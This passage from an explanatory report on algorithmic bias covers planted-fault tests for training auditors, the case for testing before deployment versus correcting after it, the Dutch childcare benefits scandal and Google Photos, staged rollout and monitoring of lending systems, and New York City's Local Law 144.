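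Teachers can make the task more realistic by planting a fault without telling engineers what it is or whether there is one. For example, they could take a sound hiring project and change a fifth of the favourable labels for older applicants to unfavourable ones. Because they know what they changed, they can mark the answers.

Researchers already test AI auditors in this way. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI agent investigates medical models with planted biases. It starts with ten observations, of which three show the bias, two show cases with the patient's demographic details swapped, and five are ordinary questions. The agent can then investigate further within a fixed budget. It must conclude that the model is biased, that it is clean, or that the evidence is inconclusive, and describe any bias in its own words. The same format would suit engineers, because real systems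 also behave normally most of the time.

### Testing whether a course works

Planted faults make it possible to measure what a course teaches. A good test could work as follows:

1. Prepare a collection of projects, each with its data, an account of how the labels were made, the objective and the results for each group. Plant a fault in half of them and write down what counts as fair in each project, since otherwise there is no right answer.
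2. Randomly choose which engineers take the course now and which take it after the study. Those who are waiting form the untrained group.
3. Have both groups inspect projects before the course, after it and several months later. Use different projects each time, and vary which engineers get which set, so that an easy set doesn't look like progress.
4. Ask for a verdict on each project, a description of the fault and the evidence for it. The graders shouldn't know who took the course.
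5. Compare the share of faulty projects that engineers flag (the hit rate) with the share of sound projects that they flag (the false-alarm rate).

Some of the sound projects should look suspicious, such as one with unequal selection rates that have a good explanation. Otherwise engineers could do well by flagging every gap. Some of the faulty projects should contain a kind of fault the course didn't cover, to test whether engineers can apply the method to something new.

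*Enhancing Media Literacy* (2024) used part of this design to study how readers detect bias in news. The researchers randomly divided participants into groups and showed every group the same 23 practice sentences. Two groups saw the biased sentences highlighted, while a control group saw no markings. Everyone then judged 23 new, unmarked sentences. Established tests of ethical reasoning are less suitable for engineers who work on AI because they weren't designed with problems such as disparities between groups in mind, as *A Framework for AI-Situated Ethical Reasoning in Engineering Education* (2026) points out.

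An invented example shows why the sound projects matter. Trainees inspect 10 faulty and 10 sound projects before a course, and another 20 afterwards:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty projects flagged | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Sound projects flagged | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Hit rate minus false-alarm rate | 30 points | 20 points |
| Flags that were correct | 4 of 5 | 8 of 14 |
| Projects judged correctly | 13 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

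After the course, trainees catch twice as many faults, but they also flag six times as many sound projects, and the gap between hits and false alarms falls from 30 points to 20. They have become more suspicious without getting better at telling faulty projects from sound ones. If the test had included only faulty projects, the course would look like a great success, because the false alarms would not show up. Catching more faults isn't enough to show skill, since someone who flagged all 20 projects without opening them would catch every fault.

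The gap can also change just because people are quicker to flag things. Psychologists separate this from ability with a measure called d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In the example, d′ falls from 1.03 to 0.59. If the trainees' ability had stayed the same and they had only become more willing to flag projects, eight hits would have come with about four false alarms instead of six. With so few projects, a difference of two false alarms could easily be due to chance, so a real study would need many trainees and many projects.

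The false alarms could matter even more at a company, because most of its projects may be sound. Suppose 10 out of 100 projects are faulty. At the rates before the course, engineers would flag 13 projects and find four faults. At the rates afterwards, they would flag 62 and find eight. The company would catch four more faults and carry out 45 more unnecessary investigations. That could be worthwhile if missing a fault is more than about 11 times as bad as an unnecessary investigation. But the company could get much the same result without a course by telling its engineers to flag anything doubtful.

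The untrained group shows how much of any improvement comes from practice with the test. If the gap rises from 30 to 50 points among trained engineers and from 30 to 40 among untrained ones, only 10 of the 20 points are due to the course.

### Using the training at work

An engineer who finds a fault may be unable to do anything about it. Abdalla and colleagues cite research in which software engineers often lacked the power to address their concerns, especially concerns about how others would use the technology. In their own survey of 129 computer science students and recent graduates looking for work, most put pay, location and workplace culture ahead of ethical issues. One said they would "take an internship from Satan" to avoid becoming homeless. All the respondents came from institutions that taught some AI ethics. The survey had no comparison group without such teaching, so it can't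 show whether the teaching had an effect, but it does show that many other things influence people's choices.

A required review can help engineers use what they have learned. If students forget about ethics during a technical task, busy engineers probably do too. Before anyone trains a model, a company could require engineers to explain briefly in writing who is missing from the data, what the label records and why it is a fair measure of what the company wants to know. It could also require the error rates for each group before release. A brief refresher at the start of a project would put the training close to the decisions, as Arslan and colleagues recommend.

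The dashboard test by Verheyden and colleagues suggested that reviews need enough time. They recommend several short assessments instead of one long session, because people also get tired.

Incentives can support or undermine a review. Altamirano and colleagues found that public health research still prioritised accuracy over fairness and seldom included formal bias checks. An engineer whose manager looks only at overall accuracy and the release date gains nothing by reporting a fault that affects a small group. The manager could also set a target for the group with the worst results, and credit engineers for documenting faults well, even if this delays the release.

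Some faults are easier for people outside engineering to see. A nurse who knew nothing about machine learning could have explained that patients who cost less aren't necessarily healthier. Domain experts should therefore join the project when the team chooses the label, since changing it later means retraining the model.

Finally, somebody needs the authority to stop a release, and that person's pay shouldn't depend on meeting the launch date. The case for these measures rests mostly on surveys and common sense, but a company can test them. It could put a project with a planted fault into its normal review queue and see whether anyone stops it, making sure the project can't reach customers if nobody does.

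### Leaving detection to AI assistants

If training people is slow and has uncertain results, companies may prefer to use AI to look for bias. Dai and colleagues built their tool so that people without deep expertise could check data and correct a model. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) presents an AI agent that reviews code written by another model and repairs social bias in it, using only the code and the task description. Such assistants can check every project and every later change. Without them, many companies may not check for bias at all, because so few engineers are trained in fairness.

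However, AI systems also make the mistakes they are supposed to catch. Bui and colleagues found that language models routinely use sensitive attributes in the pipelines they write. In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (2026), an agent that built skin-cancer models calculated no fairness measures when it was told only to be fair. When the instructions specified a measure, the agent calculated it correctly in only three of seven attempts. Newer models may do better, but engineers can't tell unless they know what a correct check looks like.

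People may also stop looking for other biases once they have an automatically generated list. In *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias* (2020), participants who reviewed a list of recommended biases tended to pay less attention to measures that the list left out. This was a short laboratory study, and experienced auditors might be more careful. But many engineers are new to the subject, and the result is relevant to them because they are the most likely to depend on an assistant.

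Engineers can reduce this risk by writing down their own concerns before they open the assistant's list. It makes sense for the assistant to do the counting and routine checks, and for engineers and domain experts to decide what the label should mean and which differences are justified. An assistant can suggest answers to those questions too, but the company is responsible for the choice and needs someone who can defend it.

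The planted-fault test works for assistants as well. A company should include some sound projects, because an assistant that flags everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The company should also compare the assistant alone, engineers alone and the two together. If engineers with an assistant catch fewer faults than the assistant does alone, they are probably dismissing correct warnings. If they miss the same faults as the assistant, they are probably relying on its list of faults.

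## Arguments for and against deploying first and correcting later

A team that has trained its engineers and chosen its tests still has to decide when to release the system, or whether to release it at all. Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) contrasted "bias-fixers", including most large technology companies, with "bias-blockers", who think AI has no place in some high-stakes decisions. Bias-fixers can still disagree about whether to look for bias before or after release.

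The case for deploying first has five premises:

1. Some biases appear only when real people use the system.
2. Somebody will notice them there.
3. The company will then correct them.
4. Until then, the harm is small or reversible.
5. The human decisions that the system replaces are no better.

A strong premise can make up for a weak one. For example, if human decisions are terrible, releasing a system may be right even if it does considerable harm before anyone corrects it.

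### What only real use can reveal

AI companies rely heavily on the first premise. OpenAI argues in *How we think about safety and alignment* that developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. In this approach, which it calls iterative deployment, the company releases more capable systems step by step, studies how people use them and gives society time to adapt. In a comment to an American government agency, OpenAI repeated its view that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab".

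OpenAI's argument for deploying first is mostly about misuse and dangerous behaviour, but it also applies to bias, because emergent bias appears only when a system is in use. Karvonen and Marks found racial gaps in language models after adding a company's description to a prompt that had seemed fair, and no laboratory can try every prompt that employers will write.

But many biases are visible before deployment, and testing shouldn't be skipped just because it misses some. The maker of the health-cost algorithm, for example, could have compared cost with illness in old records before selling it.

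Defenders of early release can point out that testers find only what they think of looking for, while millions of users will try things that no tester imagined. This is a reason to keep looking after release, but not to skip the tests before it. Even OpenAI, one of the best-known advocates of learning from use, says it assesses models both before and after deployment. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, though that proposal is about dangerous behaviour rather than unequal treatment.

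### Noticing a bias and correcting it

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan gives the best-known defence of the second and third premises in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019). The article compares two famous studies he helped to run, one of bias in people and one of bias in an algorithm.

In a 2004 study of hiring, Sendhil Mullainathan and Marianne Bertrand answered job advertisements with invented CVs, half of which had distinctively Black names. They collected advertisements every day, faxed the CVs, set up phone numbers with voicemail and waited months for employers to call. CVs with white names got 50% more callbacks. In a later study of a health-cost algorithm, Mullainathan and other researchers in effect tested hundreds of thousands of the algorithm's decisions about patients, which took technical skill but no undercover work.

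Mullainathan argues that bias is also easier to repair in algorithms than in people. The CV study showed bias on average, so it couldn't identify which firms were at fault, and changing people's minds is hard. Changing the label removed most of the bias from the health-cost algorithm, and many health systems accepted the researchers' offer of free help building a better one. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Mullainathan, Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and Cass Sunstein also argue that algorithms make it far easier to know whether discrimination has occurred, if the right safeguards are in place.

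Mullainathan is probably right that an algorithm is easier to examine than a hiring manager. That supports preferring algorithms to people, but it doesn't justify testing them late. Anyone who can test an algorithm with hundreds of thousands of questions after its release could have done so beforehand. By Mullainathan's own account, the health-cost algorithm had affected roughly 100 million people.

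He also attaches the condition of "proper regulation". Companies would have to store the data they used to build and test an algorithm, and a well-funded agency would need trained auditors to examine it. He wrote that the United States had no such regulation. Without such rules, noticing a bias depends on the company looking for it or on outsiders getting access, as Obermeyer and colleagues did in an unusual case.

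Even a company that wants to correct a bias may correct the wrong thing. Fortune (2019) reported on a study by computer scientist Manish Raghavan and colleagues of 19 hiring-software vendors. Raghavan said that vendors would point to their customers' rising diversity figures, but that recommending more people doesn't guarantee recommending the right ones. The employer with the cutoff of 60 already selects equal shares of both groups, so by that measure it has nothing to correct.

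Companies have a reason to act once a bias becomes public, since they can lose customers. They also need time to learn from each release. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* recommended "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". The blog Astral Codex Ten objected that a company serious about this would release one model, wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned all they could from it, and then release the next. OpenAI instead launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot the following February.

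Waiting for society to adapt fully is a demanding requirement, but detecting bias also takes time. A lender that replaces its model every month may never collect enough decisions from any version to tell whether that version was biased.

### Whether people decide any better

In *Keeping Algorithms Fair* (Communications of the ACM), Mullainathan says that whenever an algorithm turns out to be biased, we should worry even more about human decisions. If an algorithm learned its bias from people's past decisions, withdrawing it returns the decision to those same people.

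The amount of bias in human decisions varies a great deal, though. In the 2004 study, applications with Black names got a third fewer callbacks than those with white names. In the later experiment by Kline and his coauthors, they got roughly 9% fewer, a gap of 2.1 percentage points when 23–25% of applications led to a callback. The two studies covered different employers many years apart, so the difference doesn't prove that discrimination has declined. But defending an algorithm with the older figure means comparing it with a much more biased human process than the later experiment found.

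The gap also differed greatly between employers in the later experiment, so the same algorithm could reduce discrimination at one company and increase it at another. A company can find out which applies by measuring the gap in its own past decisions.

### Refusals before anyone detects the gap

An invented example shows how the fourth and fifth premises interact. A lender's new system approves 50% of applicants from group A and 42% of those from group B, although the groups are equally qualified. How many people must apply before the lender can detect the gap?

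The usual formula for the number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, and 1.96 is the z-test threshold. The 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting the gap if it exists, at 80%. With rates of 0.50 and 0.42, n is about 605.

By then, the system has refused about 48 people in B (8% of 605) because of the gap. There is still a one in five chance that the test misses the gap and the lender carries on.

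Whether 48 is a lot depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the lender's staff had a gap of 12 percentage points, that gap would have led them to refuse about 73 of the same 605 people.

| Gap in the human process | Refusals caused by the human gap | Effect of using the system instead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 73 | 25 fewer refusals |
| 8 points | 48 | No difference |
| 4 points | 24 | 24 more refusals |
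| None | 0 | 48 more refusals |

A small bias can do more damage than a large one before anyone detects it. If the system approved 46% of group B instead of 42%, the gap would be half as big, but the lender would need about 2,440 people in each group to detect it. By then the system would have refused about 98 people because of the gap, twice as many as with the larger gap.

The case for deploying first also depends on whether the lender can undo a refusal. It has refused 351 people in B, about 48 more than it would have at A's approval rate. It can't tell from the totals who those 48 are, so it has to reassess all 351 with a corrected system, which it can do only if it kept their applications.

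If the lender reassesses the 48 applicants after a few months, and four-fifths of them still want the loan and get it, only about ten lose the loan for good, though the others have lost time. The system could then be preferable even to staff with a gap of four points, if nobody revisits the 24 refusals that the staff's bias caused. If the decision were about urgent surgery, a reassessment months later might come too late for all 48.

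The lender could instead let its staff carry on while it tests the system on past applications. Staff with a 12-point gap would meanwhile wrongly refuse 12 of every 100 applicants from B, reaching 48 wrongful refusals after about 400 applicants. If the lender can find and fix the fault before 400 people from B have applied, testing first does less harm than deploying first. If testing takes longer, deploying first does less harm, assuming that the lender would fix the system as soon as it detected the gap.

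A lender with 605 suitable past applications from each group could run the test in an afternoon without refusing any real applicants. So the need for a large sample is a reason to deploy first only when past records don't exist or don't represent future applicants.

### What the people affected could object to

One argument for testing first is that the 48 refused applicants didn't agree to help the lender find out whether its system was biased. The refusals that reveal the bias harm them, while the lender saves money on testing.

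In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) report a similar objection by the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who helped audit pymetrics. Creel applies contractualism, a moral theory on which an arrangement is wrong if somebody affected by it could reasonably reject it. She argues that people whom every employer's algorithm screens out could reasonably reject that system if a feasible, cheap alternative would exclude fewer people rather than just different ones.

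She writes about shared algorithms, but her reasoning also applies to early deployment. If the lender could have found the gap by checking old records for an afternoon, the 48 people have a strong complaint.

However, people have not consented to being refused by biased staff either. If testing takes a year and the staff's decisions have a 12-point gap, the people they refuse during that year could reasonably object to the delay. The argument from consent therefore supports short tests much more strongly than long ones.

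Another premise is that one refused applicant can't see a pattern. Each of the 351 refused people in B knows only about their own refusal, and most of them would have been refused anyway. Complaints are therefore a poor way to find this kind of bias. Researchers found the disparities in the pymetrics data only by comparing the records of many applicants for each position.

Supporters of deploying first can reply that a lender can see patterns in its decisions that individual applicants can't. But to correct bias after release, the lender has to record which group each applicant belongs to, compare decisions across groups and be willing to act on the result. A company that skipped those steps before release, when it had the most time for them, may not take them afterwards.

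### When decisions become training data

Deploying a biased system can also damage the evidence the company needs to correct it. This happens in a feedback loop, where the system's decisions determine which records the next version learns from.

Suppose a lender approves applicants only from groups in which at least 80% of past borrowers repaid. In one small group, 90% of members would repay, but the lender has lent to only ten of them, and seven repaid. This was bad luck, since seven or fewer out of ten would repay about 7% of the time in such a group. The lender then stops lending to the group, so it gathers no new repayment data and trains each later model on the same seven out of ten.

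Lenders tend to discover and correct the opposite mistake. If nine of the ten had repaid but only 60% of the group would, the lender would keep lending, see the defaults and change its mind. But when a lender wrongly refuses people, it doesn't find out that they would have repaid. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects deployment to reveal bias, because people who suffer from bias have usually been refused something.

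Hedden and Raghavan examine a similar problem on platforms that rank job candidates. If the first few recruiters happen to scroll past somebody's profile, the platform may rate that person as a weak candidate and stop showing the profile. They simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options, with each person picking the option that had the better record so far. The simulated people failed to identify the better option more often when they all shared one record than when several groups kept separate records. With separate records, an option that had an unlucky start in one group could still do well in another.

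Developers can weaken the loop by making a system deliberately try uncertain options. Hedden and Raghavan cite a test by Li and colleagues on interview and hiring data from a large American company. An algorithm that gave a bonus to candidates whose quality was uncertain selected a more diverse group than algorithms that ranked candidates only by estimated quality. An employer might hesitate to hire a riskier candidate to improve its data, but Hedden and Raghavan point out that most large online platforms already experiment in this way.

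Feedback loops only partly support the case for testing first. A test can catch a model that starts out biased, but it can't prevent a loop that begins with bad luck after release. Human decision-makers create feedback loops too, since a manager who never hires anyone from a group never finds out how its members would have performed.

### One error repeated everywhere

A biased system can affect applicants to hundreds of companies, far more than a biased manager hiring for one department. According to Bommasani and colleagues, more than 60 of the 100 largest American companies used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue, as of May 2023. In 2026, researchers disagreed about whether such sharing is worse than having many separate algorithms.

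*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested language models from ten developers before and after post-training, the additional training that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Each prompt contained a job vacancy and two applicants, and the model chose which one to call back. The researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation year to signal race, gender and age, and collected 121,600 decisions from each version of each model.

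Post-training made the models better at matching applicants' skills to the job, and it also made their decisions more alike. The share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Among the post-trained models, that share ranged from 12.2% for the least affected demographic group to 21.7% for the most affected, mainly because of age. Post-training made the models 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, and eight of the ten models showed this shift.

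Hedden and Raghavan answer this kind of worry by arguing that a shared algorithm doesn't reduce the number of jobs, so using separate algorithms may change who is left out but not how many. If three candidates, A, B and C, apply to two firms that each hire one person, one candidate will be left out. When the firms share a ranking, C is left out if C comes last, which happens in two of the six possible rankings. When each firm has its own ranking, C is left out in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings, so C's risk is one in three either way.

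The 17.3% is not a good forecast of unemployment, because the models in the experiment all chose between the same two people. In a real market, once one employer has hired the favourite, the next employer has to choose somebody else.

When employers share one hiring algorithm, that doesn't settle who will be left out. Hedden and Raghavan accept that sharing could be worse for some group if every available algorithm had an extreme bias against one group or another. If none did, they argue, separate algorithms could be riskier, because a group can miss out on every job even when no algorithm ranks all its members last. They conclude that nobody has shown sharing to be worse in general.

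The experiment provides some evidence from real models against relying on separate algorithms too. If most developers' models disadvantage older people, an applicant aged 50 gains little when employers buy from different developers. Hedden and Raghavan also expect separate algorithms to make similar mistakes, because developers train them on overlapping data. The models in the experiment were fairly small, with 14 to 35 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the best models available today.

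Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when every decision depends on one algorithm. A single repair then helps applicants everywhere, but the error affects all of them until it is fixed. The developer of a widely shared system therefore has an unusually good reason to test it before release, since one test protects so many people.

The argument about a fixed number of jobs also applies only where something is scarce. It doesn't apply to fraud accusations, because nothing limits how many people a government can accuse.

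### The cost of waiting

People who favour early release have two answers to the case for testing first. One is that delay does harm, as in the example of the staff with a 12-point gap. While a company tests a better system, the worse process keeps refusing people, and newspapers don't report on them because nobody is measuring.

The other argument for deploying first is that laboratory testing is never finished. There are dozens of fairness measures, many combinations of groups to test and no complete list of the ways people will use a system. A company told to test until it is sure would never release anything, and it would rarely hold its own staff to the same standard.

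Both answers are strongest when the company has measured the human process and found it worse. They don't justify skipping a short test on existing records. A company can also decide in advance which tests are enough, so that testing doesn't go on indefinitely. OpenAI itself suggests restricting riskier systems to trusted users or constrained environments, so companies have options between a full public release and no release.

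### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013, the Dutch tax authority began using a model that scored childcare benefit applications by their risk of being inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model gave higher risk scores to applicants without Dutch citizenship. When the model selected someone, the authority suspended their benefits and investigated them. Minor mistakes, such as a missing signature, could lead to a demand to repay large sums at once. The authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of fraud.

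The scandal became public in 2018, five years after the model was introduced. According to Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022), it emerged in 2019 that the tax authority had used a self-learning algorithm. The Dutch data protection authority published its findings in July 2020, and a parliamentary committee published its own in December. The government fell in January 2021, and the cabinet announced a fixed sum of compensation for each victim.

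The first four premises for deploying first are all weak in this case. Anyone who read the list of features would have seen citizenship on it, so the bias could have been found without using the model. Amnesty International found that the authority hadn't assessed the risks to human rights before using the model.

Once the model was in use, the people it harmed couldn't find out what they had supposedly done wrong, because the authority refused to explain its decisions. Even the civil servants handling the cases couldn't see why someone had a high score. Whistle-blowers, lawyers, journalists and the national ombudsman raised the alarm, but the authorities failed to act. The authority also had a reason not to examine the problem closely, since it had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to pay for its fraud detection.

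The harm was substantial and irreversible. Families fell into debt, some lost their homes and some parents separated. Amnesty International criticised the compensation for ignoring individual circumstances and offering no effective redress for discrimination.

The model may also have made its own training data worse, because it kept learning while it was in use. If it learned from the investigations it had triggered, most of the errors in its new data would have come from people it had already flagged.

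The comparison with human decisions is less one-sided. In Politico, Heikkila reports that Chermaine Leysner received a letter in 2012 demanding that she repay her childcare allowance going back to 2008, and that the ordeal took nine years of her life. The authority didn't adopt the model until a year after the letter, so the model can't have caused that demand. Amnesty International likewise describes the algorithm as a small but important part of the scandal. Testing first would probably have exposed the citizenship feature, but it wouldn't have changed the policy of treating a missing signature as fraud.

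### Google Photos

Google released its Photos app in May 2015. In June, Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that it had labelled pictures of him and a friend as gorillas. He posted this publicly and Google apologised. Alciné noticed the bias about a month after the app's release, whereas the Dutch scandal took five years to become public.

Google eventually responded to the mislabelling by turning off the app's recognition of primates, a change that Biderman and colleagues date using a 2018 press report. They write that the app still couldn't recognise gorillas more than a decade after the mislabelling, but the article they cite is from 2023, about eight years after it. Eight years is still a long time for a company with Google's resources. Mullainathan claims only that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. He acknowledges that fixing them has pitfalls, and this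 case shows how serious those can be. Google could stop the insult quickly by removing a label, but teaching the model to reliably tell pictures of people and gorillas apart was much harder.

Mullainathan describes a family portrait from his childhood in which his family's faces were barely visible because the equipment had been calibrated for white skin. He compares the makers of such equipment with developers who fail to consider how varied their users are. Testing the equipment on a few people with darker skin before release would have revealed the fault.

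Google's error may have been harder to catch. Suppose the app mislabelled one in 10,000 photos of Black people this way. A test on 1,000 photos of Black people would have had only about a 10% chance of producing even one such error, and Google would have needed about 30,000 photos for a 95% chance. Users with millions of photos between them would come across the error almost immediately. So public use may reveal this bias far more easily than a laboratory test does.

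That still doesn't make early release the better choice. The app didn't replace a biased human process, and without automatic labels people would have had to search their photos themselves. A few more weeks of testing would have caused them little inconvenience, while a later correction can't undo a racist insult.

Alciné could see the mistake on his screen and show it to everyone, while the Dutch parents saw only a demand for money. A company can expect its users to report an offensive label, but they can't report a biased risk score that they never see.

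## Releasing in stages, monitoring and correcting

People can't see the risk scores that affect them, so the organisation using a score has to look for bias itself. It can start checking while the scores affect nobody, then use them in a growing share of decisions. Each step needs evidence that it is safe to continue, and someone with the power to stop the release.

### From a silent run to full use

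Suppose the lender from the earlier example wants a new system to take over decisions from its staff. It could do this in four stages:

| Stage | What the lender does | Evidence it needs to go on | Who may stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent run | The system scores every real application, but staff decide without seeing the scores | Approval rates by group for the system and the staff, on the same applicants | The manager responsible for lending decisions |
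| Reviewed pilot | Staff see the system's recommendation for a random tenth of applications, then decide | Final decisions by group, and how often staff overrule the system in each | A risk officer outside the product team |
| Wider use | The system decides a growing share of applications | A gap that is reliably below a limit fixed in advance | The risk officer, who must halt the system if the gap passes the limit |
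| Full use | The system decides all applications | Regular results for each group, including repayments | The risk officer or the board |

The silent run gives the lender two decisions on every applicant and puts nobody at additional risk. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of groups A and B. The staff approve 500 from A and 380 from B, while the system would have approved 500 and 420. Within B, the system would have accepted 90 people the staff refused, and refused 50 the staff accepted. The lender will eventually find out whether those 50 repay, because they got their loans. It won't find out about the 90 unless it lends to some of them. The silent run therefore makes the system's wrongful refusals easier to detect than the staff's.

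Managers can misread the result if they judge the system by how often it agrees with the staff, because a system that copied every staff decision would score 100% while reproducing the 12-point gap.

Small groups are easiest to measure during a silent run because it covers every application. Suppose 20,000 people apply to a lender each month and 2% of them, or 400, belong to a particular minority. The lender needs about 300 applicants from that group to have a good chance of detecting an 8-point gap between them and everyone else. A silent run would reach that number in about three weeks, while a pilot on a tenth of applications would take more than seven months.

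In the pilot, the lender should choose the applications at random, because staff might otherwise pick the easy ones. It also has to measure the final decisions, because reviewers can widen a gap between groups. Suppose the system recommends approving 50 of 100 applicants from A and 42 of 100 from B. If reviewers reverse six refusals in A but only two in B, approvals come to 56 and 44, and the gap grows from 8 points to 12. Reviewers may also change very few recommendations, like the doctors who used the health-cost algorithm. The lender can test whether reviewers catch errors by inserting a few deliberately wrong recommendations and stopping those decisions before they take effect.

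Before it sees any results, the lender should write down the gap that would halt the system. Otherwise a manager who wants to launch can argue that whatever gap turns up is acceptable. Choosing the limit requires judgement. With A's approval rate at 50%, the four-fifths rule would allow a gap of 10 points, more than the 8 points this lender is worried about.

Failing to find a statistically significant gap isn't enough to justify wider use. Suppose a lender allows a gap of up to 5 points in approval rates, and after 605 decisions in each group the rates are 50% and 47%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true gaps compatible with these results, runs from about −3 to 9 points. The observed gap isn't significant, but the true gap could easily exceed the limit. If the observed gap stayed at 3 points, the lender would need about 4,800 decisions in each group before the whole interval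 fell below 5.

Checking more often raises the chance of a false alarm. If there is no real gap and the lender runs a z-test at five evenly spaced points as the data accumulate, the chance that at least one result passes 1.96 is about 14%. Raising the threshold to 2.41 at each check brings this back to 5%, but real gaps then take longer to detect. A lender that can tolerate false alarms can keep the lower threshold and pause to investigate when a result crosses it.

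Wider use can go wrong even after a good pilot. The system may be used on people the pilot didn't include, such as applicants in another region, so the lender should start each new region with a silent run. The lender may also be unable to stop using the system because it has dismissed the staff who used to make the decisions. And a risk officer is unlikely to halt the system if every halt has to be justified but continued use doesn't. The lender could let permission to use the system expire every few months unless the officer renews it.

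### Monitoring after release

A lender knows at once whom its system approved, but it may need two years to learn who repaid. In the meantime it can track missed first payments, but this proxy will mislead the lender if people in one group more often have irregular incomes and catch up later.

A lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. To find out, it can lend to a small random sample of those it would otherwise refuse. It can also keep sending a few per cent of all applications, chosen at random, to staff who don't see the system's output. If the gap between groups grows in the system's decisions but not in the staff's, the system is the likely cause. If it grows in both, the applicants have probably changed.

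A change in who applies can create a gap between groups even though the model stays the same. Suppose a lender's system approves 60% of salaried applicants and 30% of self-employed ones, whatever their group. If the self-employed share of group B's applicants rises from 20% to 50%, the group's approval rate falls from 54% to 45%. An engineer who compares only the totals might look for a fault in the latest software update. Separate results for salaried and self-employed applicants would show that the mix of applicants had changed and the approval rate for each type had not. The lender could then ask whether it has a good reason to refuse so many self-employed people.

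A supplier may also update the model without telling the lender, so each stored decision should include the model's version, the features it received, its score and what staff did with the score.

Appeals correct individual mistakes, but they are a poor measure of bias because some people are more likely to appeal than others. Suppose the lender wrongly refuses 100 people from each group. If 30 people from A and 10 from B appeal, and every appeal succeeds, 70 people in A and 90 in B are still wrongly refused, so the appeals have created a gap. A manager who counted appeals would conclude that A had the bigger problem. Reviewing a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed would correct that impression.

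Outside auditors need the same records, including each person's demographic group, and a contract that lets them publish their findings, as the pymetrics audit contract did. An auditor who receives only a summary can check the arithmetic but can't see which jobs the company pooled or which applicants it left out.

### Choosing a correction

The right correction depends on where the fault lies, and each one can cause new problems:

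| Correction | Fault it can fix | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| New data | The data lack a group whose features predict outcomes differently | If the new labels are biased, the model learns the bias more thoroughly |
| New label | The model predicts the wrong quantity | Old cutoffs lose their meaning, and the new label may have a bias of its own |
| Changed cutoff | Too many wrongful refusals near the line | A lower cutoff for everyone admits more people who will fail, while separate cutoffs may be disparate treatment |
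| Retraining on recent records | Applicants or conditions have changed | The records show outcomes only for people the old model approved, so the new one can inherit its mistakes |
| Withdrawal | Serious harm without a quick repair | Decisions return to staff who may be more biased, or users lose a helpful service |

Changing a cutoff takes minutes but leaves the scores as they were. If the model ranks people in group B in the wrong order, a lower cutoff selects more of them, but not the people who should be selected. Retraining the model on a new label takes longer but can correct the ranking, as it did for the health-cost algorithm.

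Withdrawal can be partial. While engineers look for the cause, the lender could let the system keep approving people and send every refusal to staff. This limits the harm from wrongful refusals, though it's only practical if there are enough staff.

A correction can also hurt people the old version treated properly. Suppose a retrained model reverses 50 wrongful refusals and makes 20 new ones. A report of 30 fewer wrongful refusals would be accurate, but it would omit the 20 people who are now worse off. Engineers should run both versions on the same applications, examine the decisions that differ, and put the new version through its own silent run.

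### Remedies for people already harmed

None of these corrections helps people already rejected under the old version. A loan applicant may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, and an employer may have hired somebody else. The company has to identify the people affected, tell them, reassess them where that still helps and compensate them where it doesn't. It can't rely on them to come forward, since many won't know that a model scored them.

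If engineers overwrite a faulty model when they repair it, the company can no longer reconstruct the old version's decisions or work out whom the fault affected. Engineers should keep an unchanged copy of the old version, along with the applications it scored, for as long as privacy law allows.

### What the law requires before and after release

The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021) makes a bias audit a condition of using some hiring software. The city has enforced it since July 2023. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the main duties. Every year, an independent auditor must calculate selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

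The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it may be breaking others. The audit also leaves out age and disability. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule another conclusion. Employers initially decide for themselves whether their software fits that description, and an employer that wrongly decides it doesn't will publish nothing for anyone to check.

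The city's rules let candidates request an alternative selection process but don't require the employer to provide one. DLA Piper therefore overstates candidates' rights when it says they can "opt out" by making such a request.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 ineffective after an audit covering July 2023 to June 2025. The city department in charge had reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. That figure doesn't cover companies that published no audit.

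The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline by calling about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. Even a hotline that forwarded every complaint would miss most bias, because one candidate can't see a pattern across applicants.

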